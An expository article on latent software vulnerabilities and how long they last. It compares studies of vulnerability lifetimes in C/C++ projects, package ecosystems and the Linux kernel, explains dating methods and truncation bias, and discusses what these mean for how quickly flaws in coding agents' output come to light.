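# Latent vulnerabilities in AI-written code and the long lifetime of software bugs

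## What a latent vulnerability is and how it comes to light

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to cause harm, for instance to read other people's data, take over a machine or stop it from working. The vulnerability is latent while it is in code that people use and nobody able to fix it has noticed it. Some flaws stay latent for years while developers rewrite much of the code around them. AI systems now write a good deal of new software, so how long flaws stay latent also matters for how those systems learn.

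### The vocabulary

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave differently from what its developers intended. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, are of no use to an attacker. A weakness is a type of mistake that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products. MITRE, which maintains the public list of weakness types, defines a vulnerability in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product that someone can exploit, with damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. An exploit is the input or program an attacker uses to do this. People in the field use these terms more loosely. MITRE's *2011 CWE/SANS Top 25 Questions & Answers* calls the line between weakness and vulnerability "a deep philosophical question", and notes that "buffer overflow" can mean a programmer's error, an attack or the attack's result, depending on who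 is talking.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of types of software weakness. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* gives SQL injection (CWE-89) and the out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) as examples. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of individual vulnerabilities, each with its own number. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the CVE list covers publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so it never includes a latent one.

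Developers keep a program in a repository, which stores the code and its whole history. Each recorded, dated change is a commit. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers merge or reject, usually after another developer has read it in a code review. Tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Static analysis tools check code for known flaw patterns without running it. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs until one causes a failure.

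### The stages of a vulnerability's life

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, divide the life of a vulnerability into four phases.

| Phase | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a developer adds the flaw to the code | someone finds it |
| 2 | someone finds it | it becomes public |
| 3 | it becomes public | a fix is available |
| 4 | a fix is available | every affected machine has the fix |

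Any of these phases can be absent. If a researcher reports a flaw privately and the vendor announces it together with the fix, there is no phase 3. A vendor who patches silently never discloses the flaw.

The usual measure of waiting time is the vulnerability lifetime, the time from the vulnerability-contributing commit (a commit that helped introduce the flaw) to the commit that fixed it. It covers phases 1 to 3 together. Repositories record both dates, but often not the day someone first found the flaw. A discovery rate, the chance per unit of time that someone finds a still hidden flaw, concerns the end of phase 1. Security tests of AI-written code apply to the very start of that phase or just before it, and counts of CVEs traced to AI tools include only flaws that have already reached disclosure. Phase 4 has its own literature, on how fast people install patches.

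Even the two recorded dates involve choices, because one CVE may have several contributing commits. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite a flaw in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth drivers that goes back to five commits spread over eight years. In another kernel case, developers introduced a flaw in 2015, removed it about a year later in a clean-up without recognising it as a security problem, brought it back six months after that with a new feature, and fixed it within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first contributing commit to the last fixing one. They use the commit date, although users get the change only when maintainers merge it, on average about 20 days later. That delay is small compared with lifetimes of years.

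### Why a flaw can pass every test

Suppose a web page looks up customers by surname. Its developer tries "Smith" and gets Smith's record, then tries a name that no customer has and gets an empty page, so both tests pass. But the program builds its database command by pasting in the visitor's text, so a visitor who types a fragment of the database's own language can make the database run it and return every customer's record. This vulnerability is called SQL injection. The tests missed it because they checked only what the developer intended the page to do.

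A developer who thought of the attack could write a test for it, but testing every possible input is impractical. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and running them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Real programs also depend on stored data and the timing of events, which makes the number of possible cases far larger.

Fuzzing and static analysis find some of the flaws that ordinary tests miss, but both have limits. The kernel fuzzer Syzkaller does well with single requests to the kernel but struggles with network code, where a flaw may show only after a particular sequence of valid packets, according to Qu's (2026) analysis of the history of Linux kernel bug fixes, *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*. Static analysis needs a pattern to look for, and MITRE points out that it can find problems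 in code but not in a system's design.

### A leak in Linux, 2006 to 2025

One of the oldest networking bugs in Qu's data is in netfilter, the part of the Linux kernel that filters and tracks network connections. The kernel keeps a table of current connections, and an administrator's program can request a dump, which is a copy of the whole table. A long table does not fit into one message, so the kernel sends it in pieces and has to record where it stopped. McHardy (2006), in *[NETFILTER]: ctnetlink* changed the code so that it took a reference to the last entry it had dumped and tried to continue from there. Each entry has a counter of the references to it. Each part of the kernel that uses the entry adds one to the counter and subtracts one when it finishes, and the kernel frees the entry's memory when the counter reaches zero.

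The new code could deadlock. Taking away the last reference destroys the entry, and destroying it requires a lock that the dumping code was already holding, so the kernel would wait for itself forever. In August of that year McHardy (2006), in a second *[NETFILTER]: ctnetlink* commit, cured this by releasing the reference only after the code had let go of the lock. (Qu describes the change as the removal of a release call. The commit moves it.)

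Nineteen years later, Westphal (2025), in *netfilter*, reported a leak in the same function and attributed it to that fix. The leak occurs when a piece of the dump stops at the same entry where it resumed. The code has already added one to that entry's counter, and it now adds another that it never subtracts. When someone shuts down the network environment the entry belongs to (each container on a server typically has one), the kernel's clean-up routine waits forever for the counter to reach zero.

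Testing the dump's contents would not have revealed the leak, because the leak does not corrupt the list of connections. It only leaves a counter too high by one, which does no visible harm until shutdown. In May 2025 Westphal (2025), in *selftests*, posted a new stress test for connection tracking, which checks, among other things, that a dump has the right number of entries and that resizing the table under heavy traffic works. The expected output he posted with it shows PASS on every check, although the leak was in the kernel at the time. Westphal then extended the test to dump the table continuously during resizing. Running the extended test in a loop exposed the fault after about 20 minutes on average, when a kernel process got stuck spinning in the clean-up routine. Qu says the bug lasted 19 years because nobody ran this sequence for two decades, which is true in a sense, but the test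 was only three months old when the fix appeared.

After finding one leak, Westphal noticed what looked like the same mistake in a neighbouring function and fixed both in the same patch series. Flaws often come to light this way, but somebody has to find the first one.

Westphal's fix went to the kernel's public mailing lists on 7 August 2025, four weeks before the formal disclosure on 4 September in NVD's *CVE-2025-38721 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-38721 kernel* (2025) rates the vulnerability low, and Westphal's message describes a malfunction but no attack. The bug still qualifies as a vulnerability because the CVE definition quoted on NVD's *Vulnerabilities* page includes harm to availability, which a clean-up that never ends can cause.

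### Hard cases

A routine might reserve memory for a list by multiplying the number of items by four bytes and storing the product as a 32-bit number, which can be at most 4,294,967,295. For 1,073,741,825 items, the product exceeds that limit and wraps round to 4, so the routine reserves four bytes and then writes more than a billion items, nearly all of them past the end of that memory. Qu lists overflows in size calculations among the patterns common in kernel bugs that survive for more than ten years. If the only code that calls this routine never passes it more than 100 items, the mistake is still real, and a static analysis tool may well flag it, but no input can trigger it. It is a weakness but not yet a vulnerability, a term MITRE reserves for weaknesses in deployed software that attackers may be able to reach under the right conditions. What counts as reachable is partly a matter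 of policy. For example, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's criteria for assigning CVE numbers treat functions that developers have marked as internal as outside the supported security boundary. A count of a scanning tool's warnings can therefore include weaknesses that are not vulnerabilities.

Then a second developer adds a feature that calls the same routine with a number taken from the network. The routine is unchanged, but it is now part of a vulnerability. MITRE's "composite" category covers a related situation, in which two or more weaknesses must be present together and removing any one of them removes or sharply reduces the risk. Dating the flaw is harder, because one can count from the faulty multiplication or from the later change that exposed it. If both commits count as contributing to the vulnerability, Alexopoulos and colleagues use the earlier one.

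The netfilter leak looks like a case of this. By convention, kernel developers who fix a bug add a "Fixes" line naming the commit that introduced it. The figure of 19 years comes from Westphal's line, which names the deadlock fix of August 2006. In that version, however, the function ends by releasing the entry from which it had resumed, which appears to cancel the surplus reference. Zhang's *netfilter*, a May 2017 patch for a different fault, added a step just before this release that erases the stored place if it still points to that entry. The code then has no record of the remaining reference and cannot release it. If this reading of the code is right, the leak is about eight years old, and the 2006 commit only made it possible. Westphal's message does not mention the 2017 patch, so 19 years is best taken as the age according to the Fixes line.

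In a third kind of case, an attacker finds a flaw and uses it quietly while the maintainers don't know it exists. Phase 1 is over, since somebody has found the flaw, but the flaw is still latent in the sense used here because nobody able to fix it has noticed it. This is the worst period for users. A lifetime computed from commits does not separate it from the years when nobody knew about the flaw, and the attacker has good reason not to record the date of discovery.

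### Coding agents and the question of timing

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a change to a program, writes and runs the code, then revises and submits it. This takes many steps, which a person may supervise closely or hardly at all. The agent's code enters repositories through the same commits and pull requests as human-written code, and its flaws go through the same phases.

A programmer who learns of an old mistake can fix it and stop making it. A model's habits change only when its developers train it further or train a successor, using whatever evidence of its flaws is available by then. If tests, reviews or automated searches find most of the flaws in agents' code early, training can correct the habits behind them. If the flaws are found years later, the model that wrote them may be long out of use, and its successors may already have picked up the same habits. The question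 is which case is more common, and for which kinds of flaw.

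## How long vulnerabilities stay in code

Published averages for the lifetime of a vulnerability range from about two years to more than eight. They vary partly because flaws are found much sooner in some projects than in others, and partly because researchers use different methods to decide when a flaw began. The end of a lifetime is easy to date because developers often put the CVE number in the message of the commit that fixes the flaw, or the CVE's database entry links to that commit. Developers seldom record which earlier commit introduced the flaw, so researchers have to work backwards from the fix.

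### Dating a flaw from its fix

Most open-source projects keep their history in a system called Git. Its "git blame" command shows which commit last changed each line of a file, and when. Suppose a fix rewrites a line that copies a visitor's name into memory without checking its length. Running git blame on the version just before the fix shows the last commit to change that line. If nobody has edited the line since its author wrote it, that commit introduced the flaw. Usually, though, the fix changes several lines that were last edited in different years, and some of those edits only renamed a variable. The command then returns several candidate commits, and the researcher needs a rule for choosing among them.

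Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, studied 3,094 CVEs in 682 open-source projects. They estimated when each vulnerability was introduced by taking the most recent date among the lines that its fix deleted or modified. This gives a lower bound on the vulnerability's lifetime, provided the fix changes the code at fault, which it did in 24 of the 25 patches they checked by hand. The bound can be far too low. It was under ten days for 6.5% of the CVEs, and inspection showed that someone had happened to edit the same code shortly before the fix. The method also fails for fixes that only add lines, because new lines have no history, so Li and Paxson ignored these commits, which made up 22.8% of the total.

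That gap matters for security flaws, since many of them consist of a missing check. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore also run git blame on the code next to an addition. Their method skips tests, comments, blank lines and files in languages other than C and C++. It looks up every line that the fix removed, and the lines just before and after each added block, unless the block is a new function, which a developer could have put anywhere. For a single added line, it looks up the neighbours only if the line calls a function or contains a keyword such as "if" or "return". The estimated date of introduction is then the average date of all the commits that git blame returned, weighted by how often it returned each one:

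d_h = d_ref + [b₁(d₁ − d_ref) + … + bₙ(dₙ − d_ref)] / (b₁ + … + bₙ)

Here d_h is the estimated date, d₁ to dₙ are the dates of the candidate commits, and b₁ to bₙ are how many times git blame returned each commit. The reference date d_ref only serves to turn dates into numbers, and any choice of d_ref gives the same estimate.

In a hypothetical example, a fix on day 3,000 of a project's history deletes ten lines that trace back to three commits. Day 0 is the reference date.

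| Commit | Day | Times returned | Day × times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1,500 | 3 | 4,500 |
| C | 2,800 | 2 | 5,600 |
| Total | | 10 | 10,100 |

The weighted average puts the flaw's introduction at day 1,010 (10,100 / 10), for an estimated lifetime of 1,990 days. Li and Paxson's rule picks commit C and gives 200 days. An older tool, VCCFinder, picks the commit that git blame returns most often, here A, giving 3,000 days. VCCFinder's creators put its accuracy at 96%, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found about 40% when they checked it against known cases. Nobody committed anything on day 1,010, so the weighted average can't be the exact date the flaw was introduced. If B introduced it, the estimated lifetime is 490 days too long, and if A did, it is 1,010 days too short.

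To see how such errors add up, Alexopoulos and colleagues used 1,171 CVEs whose contributing commits people had already identified, mostly members of Ubuntu's security team. These are the average errors, in days:

| Project | Known cases | True mean lifetime | Error of Li and Paxson's rule | Error of weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 885 | 1,331 | −324 | +163 |
| Chromium | 226 | 754 | −370 | −38 |
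| Apache httpd | 60 | 1,890 | −600 | +22 |
| All | 1,171 | 1,248 | −347 | +117 |

The weighted average overestimates lifetimes by about a third as much as the lower bound underestimates them. But its errors have a standard deviation of 933 days, so its estimate for any single flaw may easily be wrong by two or three years. The method works for averages because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. The random part of the error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues put the 95% margin at ±395 days for 20 flaws, ±250 for 50 and ±176 for 100, and report no mean for fewer than 20.

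These margins assume that the method has no consistent bias, though, and a larger sample would not correct one. The overshoot of 117 days comes almost entirely from Linux, and the other eight projects in the study have no known cases to check against. If the method overshoots by 117 days on every flaw without a known date, the study's overall mean is about 90 days, or 6%, too long, which is tolerable for a figure of four years. Git blame also can't look past a repository's first commit. Alexopoulos and colleagues dropped the known Linux cases that led back to that commit, because those flaws were older than the Git history.

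According to *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), a commit that introduces a kernel vulnerability typically adds 94 lines and touches three files, while fixes are mostly small patches. Small fixes make the original commit harder to find because they give git blame only a few lines to trace.

### Eleven C and C++ projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues chose eleven open-source projects that use mainly C or C++ and have at least 100 CVEs each. They could link 5,914 of the projects' 11,959 recorded CVEs to a fixing commit, and they assigned a lifetime to 5,436 of those. The method can't handle the fixes for the rest, for instance because they changed no C or C++ file. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, a little over four years, and the median was 1,078 days, just under three years.

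| Project | CVEs linked to a fix | Mean lifetime (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 1,580 | 758 | 585 |
| FFmpeg (video tools) | 277 | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox (browser) | 1,498 | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,473 | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| Qemu (machine emulator) | 213 | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Wireshark (network analyser) | 314 | 1,834 | 1,475 |
| Apache httpd (web server) | 132 | 1,900 | 1,576 |
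| Postgres (database) | 76 | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 144 | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP (language interpreter) | 281 | 2,872 | 2,676 |
| Tcpdump (traffic recorder) | 115 | 3,169 | 3,236 |

The same study also gives a mean of 1,943 days, the plain average of the eleven project means, in which Tcpdump's 115 flaws count as much as Chromium's 1,580. Chromium, Firefox and Linux supply about three quarters of the flaws, and all three have means below 1,943, so averaging over flaws gives a lower result. Weighting each project's mean by its number of linked CVEs gives about 1,470 days, close to the published 1,501. The two differ partly because some linked CVEs received no lifetime. The published counts per project also add up to slightly more than 5,914. The 1,501-day mean better describes a typical recorded flaw, and the 1,943-day mean a typical project on this list.

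Within the sample, the lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution with the density

f(x) = (1/1,501) · e^(−x/1,501)

where x is the lifetime in days. Its half-life, the time by which half the flaws have a fix, is ln 2 × 1,501 ≈ 1,041 days, against a measured median of 1,078. The curve also does well elsewhere. For example, it predicts that 22% of the flaws have a fix within 376 days, and the actual share is 20%. It fits significantly better than a power law or a lognormal distribution. Above about 5,000 days it breaks down, because an exponential curve never quite reaches zero, whereas no flaw can be older than the code it is in. Only 2% of the sample lies out there.

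Under an exponential distribution, a flaw's chance of being fixed in the next year doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. With a mean of 1,501 days, that chance is 1 − e^(−365/1,501), or about 22%. So among the flaws in this sample that had lasted one year, roughly 22% were fixed in the following year, and the same was true of those that had lasted eight. This is consistent with people finding flaws more or less at random, without finding the easy ones first. The sample contains only flaws that somebody found and fixed, so 22% is not the chance that somebody will find a flaw written today.

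If flaws in agents' code followed the same curve, a model's developers who waited a year for user reports would learn of about a fifth of the flaws that would ever be found. After three years, they would know of about half.

### Why the average keeps rising

When Alexopoulos and colleagues sorted the CVEs by the year of the fix, the mean lifetime rose by about 43 days per year. The dating method probably didn't create this trend, because for the Linux cases with known dates it estimated a rise of 163 days per year, close to the true figure of 155. Chromium, Linux and Apache httpd show clear upward trends. Qemu, OpenSSL, PHP and Postgres also show increases, but with fewer data, and the remaining four projects show no particular trend.

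Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that developers are probably adding flaws about as fast as they remove them, or faster. The average age of the flaws they fix would also rise if they were clearing a backlog of old flaws and adding few new ones. In 2010 the journalist Jonathan Corbet reported a kernel developer's view that most of the vulnerabilities then coming to light were very old and had been found by new static analysis tools. Alexopoulos and colleagues think a shrinking backlog is an unlikely explanation, because a shift from new flaws to old ones should change the shape of the age distribution. In their data the distribution stays exponential and only stretches toward older ages.

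Part of the rise must have a simpler cause, which is that the projects themselves are getting older. A five-year-old project can't contain a ten-year-old flaw, so the average lifetime can rise as a project ages even if nobody works any differently. To test the connection, Alexopoulos and colleagues ran git blame on Firefox, Chromium, Linux and httpd as they stood on 1 July of each year to find how long ago each line had last changed. The average age of the code and the average lifetime of vulnerabilities moved together in all four projects, including Firefox, where both fell slightly.

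The fixed vulnerabilities were younger than the code as a whole, and in Chromium the gap widened over the years. Alexopoulos and colleagues read this as a sign that some old code matures, meaning it has few flaws left to find. The same pattern would appear if people had stopped searching the old code. They doubt that vulnerability hunters treat old and even older code very differently, but their data can't rule it out. Comparing raw lifetimes between projects is unfair to the older ones, so they suggest comparing the ratio of vulnerability lifetime to code age instead.

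### Other measurements

Researchers get very different lifetimes from similar data when they measure from different starting points. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues (2022) traced 3,663 CVEs in 1,096 GitHub projects and found that 61% took more than one commit to introduce. They measure from the last contributing commit, since the flaw is complete only then, and get a median of 511 days and a mean of 948. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure from the first. In the cases with several commits, the gap between the first and the last averages 1,520 days, so measuring from the first would raise Iannone and colleagues' mean from 948 days (2.6 years) to about 1,870 (5.1 years).

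The last commit that contributed to a vulnerability is the better starting point for measuring how long users were exposed. The first is arguably better for measuring how long a bad habit went uncorrected, because that is when somebody first wrote the kind of code that later caused trouble. The size of the gap between the two is uncertain, because wrongly included commits can widen it. When two members of Iannone's team checked 376 pairs of CVEs and commits by hand, only 68% were correct. Most of the errors came from fixes that mixed the repair with unrelated changes.

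Studies of software packages usually work from release dates. A package is a library that other programs download and reuse, and a package ecosystem is the collection for one language, such as npm for JavaScript. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) covers six ecosystems and reports that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks before disclosure. Fixing it then takes 4.4 weeks. If that ratio holds elsewhere, almost all of a vulnerability's lifetime passes before anyone reports it, and a lifetime measured from commits is a reasonable estimate of the latent period.

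The 218-week figure is doubtful. Security advisories often list the affected releases as "version X and before", and GitHub counted from the earliest version this could include. GitHub acknowledges in a footnote that this method "likely skews long", since the flaw often entered the code much closer to the fix. Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021), in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, reviewed several hundred CVEs and patches. They found that "version X and before" is almost always wrong if taken literally, and avoided projects that routinely use it. For three encryption libraries with better records, they measured a median of 4.18 years from the first affected release to the release of the patch.

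In *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz also count from the first vulnerable release to the first fixed one. Average lifetimes range from 847 days for Rust's Crates to 1,473 for RubyGems. Across ecosystems, the average rose 85% over the study period, from 1,056 to 1,956 days. (The paper's introduction gives 95%, which doesn't match these figures.) They take this as evidence that more contributors do not mean shorter lifetimes. As with the C projects, some of the rise would happen anyway as packages get older. They also use GitHub's advisory database, so advisories that give only the last affected version may have lengthened some of these lifetimes too.

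*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2019) measures the lifetime of Android flaws over the longest possible span, from the first line of code associated with a flaw to Google's security bulletin about it. The average is still only about 1,350 days, but Android was young at the time, which limited how long a flaw could have existed. The first commercial Android phone dates from 2008. Ending the span at Google's bulletin lengthens the average, because for flaws in the Linux kernel the bulletin came 325 days on average after Linux's own fix.

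| Study | Start | End | Sample | Lifetime (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | most recent candidate commit | fixing commit | 682 open-source projects | half of the project medians above 438 |
| Iannone and colleagues | last contributing commit | last fixing commit | 1,096 GitHub projects | median 511, mean 948 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | first contributing commit if known, otherwise weighted average | last fixing commit | 11 C and C++ projects | median 1,078, mean 1,501 |
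| Akhavani and colleagues | first vulnerable release | first fixed release | 8 package ecosystems | means from 847 to 1,473 |
| Farhang and colleagues | first associated line of code | security bulletin | Android | mean about 1,350 |
| GitHub | earliest version possibly affected | disclosure | 6 package ecosystems | typically 1,526 |
| Blessing and colleagues | first affected release | release of the patch | 3 encryption libraries | median 1,527 |

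Three of these figures are close, at 1,501, 1,526 and 1,527 days, but this is mostly coincidence. One is a mean over commits in C projects, another is a typical value that is probably an overestimate, and the last is a median for encryption libraries. They still support the rough claim that known vulnerabilities have often lasted several years.

"Lifetime" can refer to different periods. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) uses "CVE lifetime" for the time during which a flaw is publicly visible and possibly still unfixed. This period begins at about the time the latent period ends. The paper's title is easily confused with that of Iannone and colleagues' paper.

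### Types of flaw and kinds of software

Coding agents may be more prone to some types of flaw than others, so it matters whether some types last longer. Two of the studies above seem to disagree on this. Li and Paxson's lower bounds varied widely by type. The median was 230 days for SQL injection and 290 for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in other visitors' browsers. The median for buffer overflows, where a program writes or reads past the end of a block of memory, was 781 days.

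Alexopoulos and colleagues sorted their CVEs into six broad categories and at first saw differences too, with mean lifetimes from 1,346 to 1,761 days. But when they looked at Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately, they found no statistically significant difference between categories in any of them. Firefox came closest, with a difference that would arise by chance about one time in thirteen. The category with the longest mean lifetime overall, which covers errors such as infinite loops and division by zero, had the shortest in Firefox.

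They explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data vanishes or reverses within each group. Suppose flaws of every type last two years in one project and seven in another. If 80% of the input errors are in the first project and 80% of the memory errors are in the second, the average lifetime across both projects is three years for input errors and six for memory errors. Memory errors then seem twice as hard to find, although both types last equally long within each project.

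This doesn't refute Li and Paxson's result, which they report did not change when they balanced the data across projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied browsers, servers and system tools written in C and C++, which are unlikely to contain much SQL injection. They also used coarse categories, grouping SQL injection with many other failures to check input. Their finding holds for broad types of flaw within a large C or C++ project. It leaves open whether flaws in web applications are found sooner than flaws in system software, which may be the more useful comparison for coding agents.

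Iannone and colleagues agree with Li and Paxson on that comparison. In their sample, developers fixed input errors sooner than average, while flaws in C projects, especially memory errors, tended to last longer. They suggest that developers fixed input errors sooner because good static analysis tools exist for them. Li and Paxson add that thousands of visitors may use a faulty web page, and that the error is often in a small piece of code that is easy to reason about. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested them. The 230 days for SQL injection is also a lower bound. The rule behind it gave lifetimes that were almost a year too short on average in the cases Alexopoulos and colleagues could check, so the true lifetimes could be well over a year.

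Vulnerabilities also have long lifetimes in languages other than C. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python prevent most of the memory errors that are common in C. Akhavani and colleagues left C and C++ out of their lifespan comparison and still found averages of 847 to 1,473 days across ecosystems for largely memory-safe languages. Rust has the lowest average, but its first stable version came out only in 2015, so its packages have had less time to accumulate old flaws. The comparison can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of its age.

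Developers can also repeat the mistake that causes SQL injection many times before anyone corrects it. In Iannone and colleagues' sample, a SQL injection vulnerability took a median of four contributing commits, twice the figure for all vulnerabilities. The extreme case is a flaw in Exponent CMS, a program for running websites, which they traced to 205 commits. That count is probably inflated, because the fix was enormous and also repaired other flaws. But when they read the contributing commits, they found that developers had kept adding unprotected database queries across many files until someone fixed them together in a single commit.

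## What samples of fixed bugs leave out

Every lifetime given so far belongs to a flaw that somebody found and fixed. Flaws that were still hidden when the researchers collected their data are missing from the samples, an omission statisticians call right truncation. Among flaws written at the same time, the missing ones last longest, so the average lifetime comes out too short.

Truncation is harder to deal with than the more familiar problem of censoring. When a drug trial ends, the doctors don't know how long the surviving patients will live, but they know how many there are and can allow for them. Nobody knows how many hidden flaws a program has. For this reason, Rescorla calls the censoring in his data "extensive and unmeasurable" in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, an early attempt to measure how fast people find vulnerabilities.

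To learn about the hidden flaws, we would need to know the discovery rate (called the hazard in survival analysis). Over a year, this is roughly the number of flaws people find divided by the number that were hidden at the start. If a project finds and fixes 20 flaws in a year, the rate is 20% if 100 were hidden at the start, but only 1% if 2,000 were. We can't calculate the rate from records of fixes alone because they don't show how many flaws were hidden at the start.

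### Why young code seems to have short-lived flaws

Suppose a company releases a program with 1,000 flaws in it and adds no more. Suppose also that lifetimes are exponential with a mean of 1,501 days, the figure from Alexopoulos and colleagues' sample, and that this holds for every flaw, including those nobody has found yet. Writing θ for the true mean and T for the days since release, the share of flaws found by day T is

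1 − e^(−T/θ)

and the mean lifetime of those found is

θ − T · e^(−T/θ) / (1 − e^(−T/θ))

After 700 days, a fraction e^(−700/1,501), or 0.6273, of the flaws are still hidden, so people have found about 373 of the 1,000. The mean lifetime of these 373 flaws is 1,501 − 700 × 0.6273 / 0.3727, or about 323 days. Because lifetimes are exponentially distributed, the 627 hidden flaws will last another 1,501 days on average, regardless of their current age, for an average total lifetime of 2,201 days. A researcher who averaged only the found flaws on day 700 would report a mean lifetime of less than a year, when the true mean for all the flaws is over four years.

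The result hardly depends on how well the flaws are hidden:

| True mean lifetime (days) | Share found by day 700 | Mean lifetime of those found (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75% | 271 |
| 1,501 | 37% | 323 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 346 |

The true mean lifetime is twenty times longer in the last row than in the first, but the observed mean is only 75 days longer. No flaw found by day 700 can have lasted more than 700 days, and when discovery is slow, discoveries are spread almost evenly over the period, so the average lifetime of the flaws found is close to 350 days. With 100 known flaws, chance could move that average by about 40 days either way, enough to hide the difference between the second and third rows. The share of flaws found differs greatly between the rows, but calculating it requires knowing how many flaws there were in total.

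The bias fades so slowly that, with a true mean of 1,501 days, the flaws found in the first ten years would still have a mean lifetime of only about 1,149 days. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe no correction for truncation, so their own figure of 1,501 days probably underestimates the mean lifetime of all flaws. Rescorla ran into the same effect in a set of vulnerabilities published between 1997 and 2002. Many of the programs had come out during those years and could not contain old flaws, so a chart of flaws by age would have sloped downwards even if the flaws were not running out.

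Most AI-written code is less than two years old, so the flaws that people have found in it must have short lifetimes, whether agents write flaws that are easy to find or flaws that will last for decades. The example above assumes that all the code appeared on day 0. If developers had added it at a steady pace over the 700 days, they would have found only 20% of its flaws, and those flaws would have had a mean lifetime of only about 216 days. Comparing such a figure with the four-year average for human-written C code would be meaningless. A fair comparison would need human-written code of the same age that people had searched equally hard.

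Truncation can also distort the mix of flaws. Imagine that an agent writes two types of flaw equally often, one lasting a year on average and the other eight years. After 700 days, people will have found 85% of the first type and 21% of the second. Four fifths of the known flaws will be of the first type, and developers who trained the next model on them would see little of the second, which makes up half of the flaws the agent wrote.

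### 125,183 bugs in Linux

The largest set of bug lifetimes comes from Qu, who in January 2026 collected every fix in the Linux kernel's Git history with a Fixes line naming the commit that introduced the bug. The set contains 125,183 pairs of bugs and fixes. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7 years. Developers fixed 57% of these bugs within a year and 86.5% within five.

Hardly any of these bugs are known vulnerabilities, although Qu often calls them that. Only 158 of the records mention a CVE number. This is an undercount, since Alexopoulos and colleagues linked 1,473 kernel CVEs to fixes, but even 1,473 would be little more than 1% of the total. Kernel vulnerabilities in that study had a mean lifetime of 4.7 years, more than twice Qu's average for bugs. Part of the gap may exist because the two studies date flaws differently. But vulnerabilities can also be expected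 to last longer because, according to Rescorla, ordinary bugs often cause obvious failures in normal use, whereas people seldom trigger a vulnerability by accident and have to look for it.

Truncation affects all of Qu's figures to some degree. The 86.5% is too high, for example, because a bug introduced after January 2021 could not have lasted five years by the time of the count. Qu's first, smaller sample contained only fixes from 2025 and gave a longer mean of 2.8 years, with a median of one year. This sample is arguably less biased than the full history, although Qu regards it as the biased one because it contains many very old bugs that developers had only just found. The kernel's Git history begins in April 2005, so a fix from 2010 can't be traced to a bug more than five years old, while a fix from 2025 can be for a bug up to 20 years old. The full history therefore includes many fixes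 from years when only young bugs could appear in the data. If developers introduced the same number of bugs every year and the discovery rate never changed, the ages of the bugs fixed in a late year such as 2025 would be close to the true lifetimes.

Neither condition holds exactly. Developers add more code to the kernel than they used to, which makes the bugs fixed in 2025 younger on average, while a burst of interest in old code makes them older. Networking shows signs of such a burst, with a mean age of 5.2 years for bugs fixed in 2025 and 2.9 years for the full history. For graphics drivers, the mean was 1.4 years in both. So 2.8 years is a fair estimate of how old a kernel bug is when somebody fixes it today, but not of how long a bug written today will last.

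Qu also sorted the bugs by the year in which developers introduced them:

| Year introduced | Bugs | Mean lifetime (years) | Fixed within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,033 | 9.9 | 0% |
| 2014 | 3,991 | 3.9 | 31% |
| 2018 | 11,334 | 1.7 | 54% |
| 2022 | 11,090 | 0.8 | 69% |

Qu warns that the fall in mean lifetime is largely an artefact, because a bug introduced in 2022 has not had time to last ten years. Qu considers the last column the fairer comparison. It rises from 0% to 69%, which Qu takes as real progress, probably due to better fuzzing, better static analysis and more reviewers.

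The 0% is hard to believe, because kernel developers surely fixed some of the bugs introduced in 2010 within a year. More likely, they were not yet adding Fixes lines, a convention that Qu (2026), in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, credits to the kernel developer Dan Carpenter. Bugs introduced and fixed before the convention took hold would be missing from the data, leaving only the long-lived bugs from 2010. The small number of bugs from that year fits this explanation.

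The 69% has the opposite problem. It is a share of only those 2022 bugs that developers had fixed by January 2026, about three and a half years later on average, so it leaves out the bugs still hidden. Under the exponential curve with a mean of 1,501 days, 22% of flaws are found in the first year, but someone who counted after three and a half years would get 38%, because the total would include only the flaws found by then. If developers find and fix about 3,100 more bugs from 2022, the 69% will drop to 54%, the same as for 2018. Those bugs would make up 22% of the final total, and all of them would be more than about three years old when fixed. That is quite possible, given that 13.5% of all the bugs in Qu's data lasted more than five years.

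Truncation can't affect one comparison, the number of bugs fixed within a year, because every bug from 2018 and 2022 has had its full first year. Developers fixed about 6,100 of the 2018 bugs in that time and about 7,700 of the 2022 bugs. The increase of a quarter may mean that developers found bugs faster, but they may also have introduced more of them or added Fixes lines more often.

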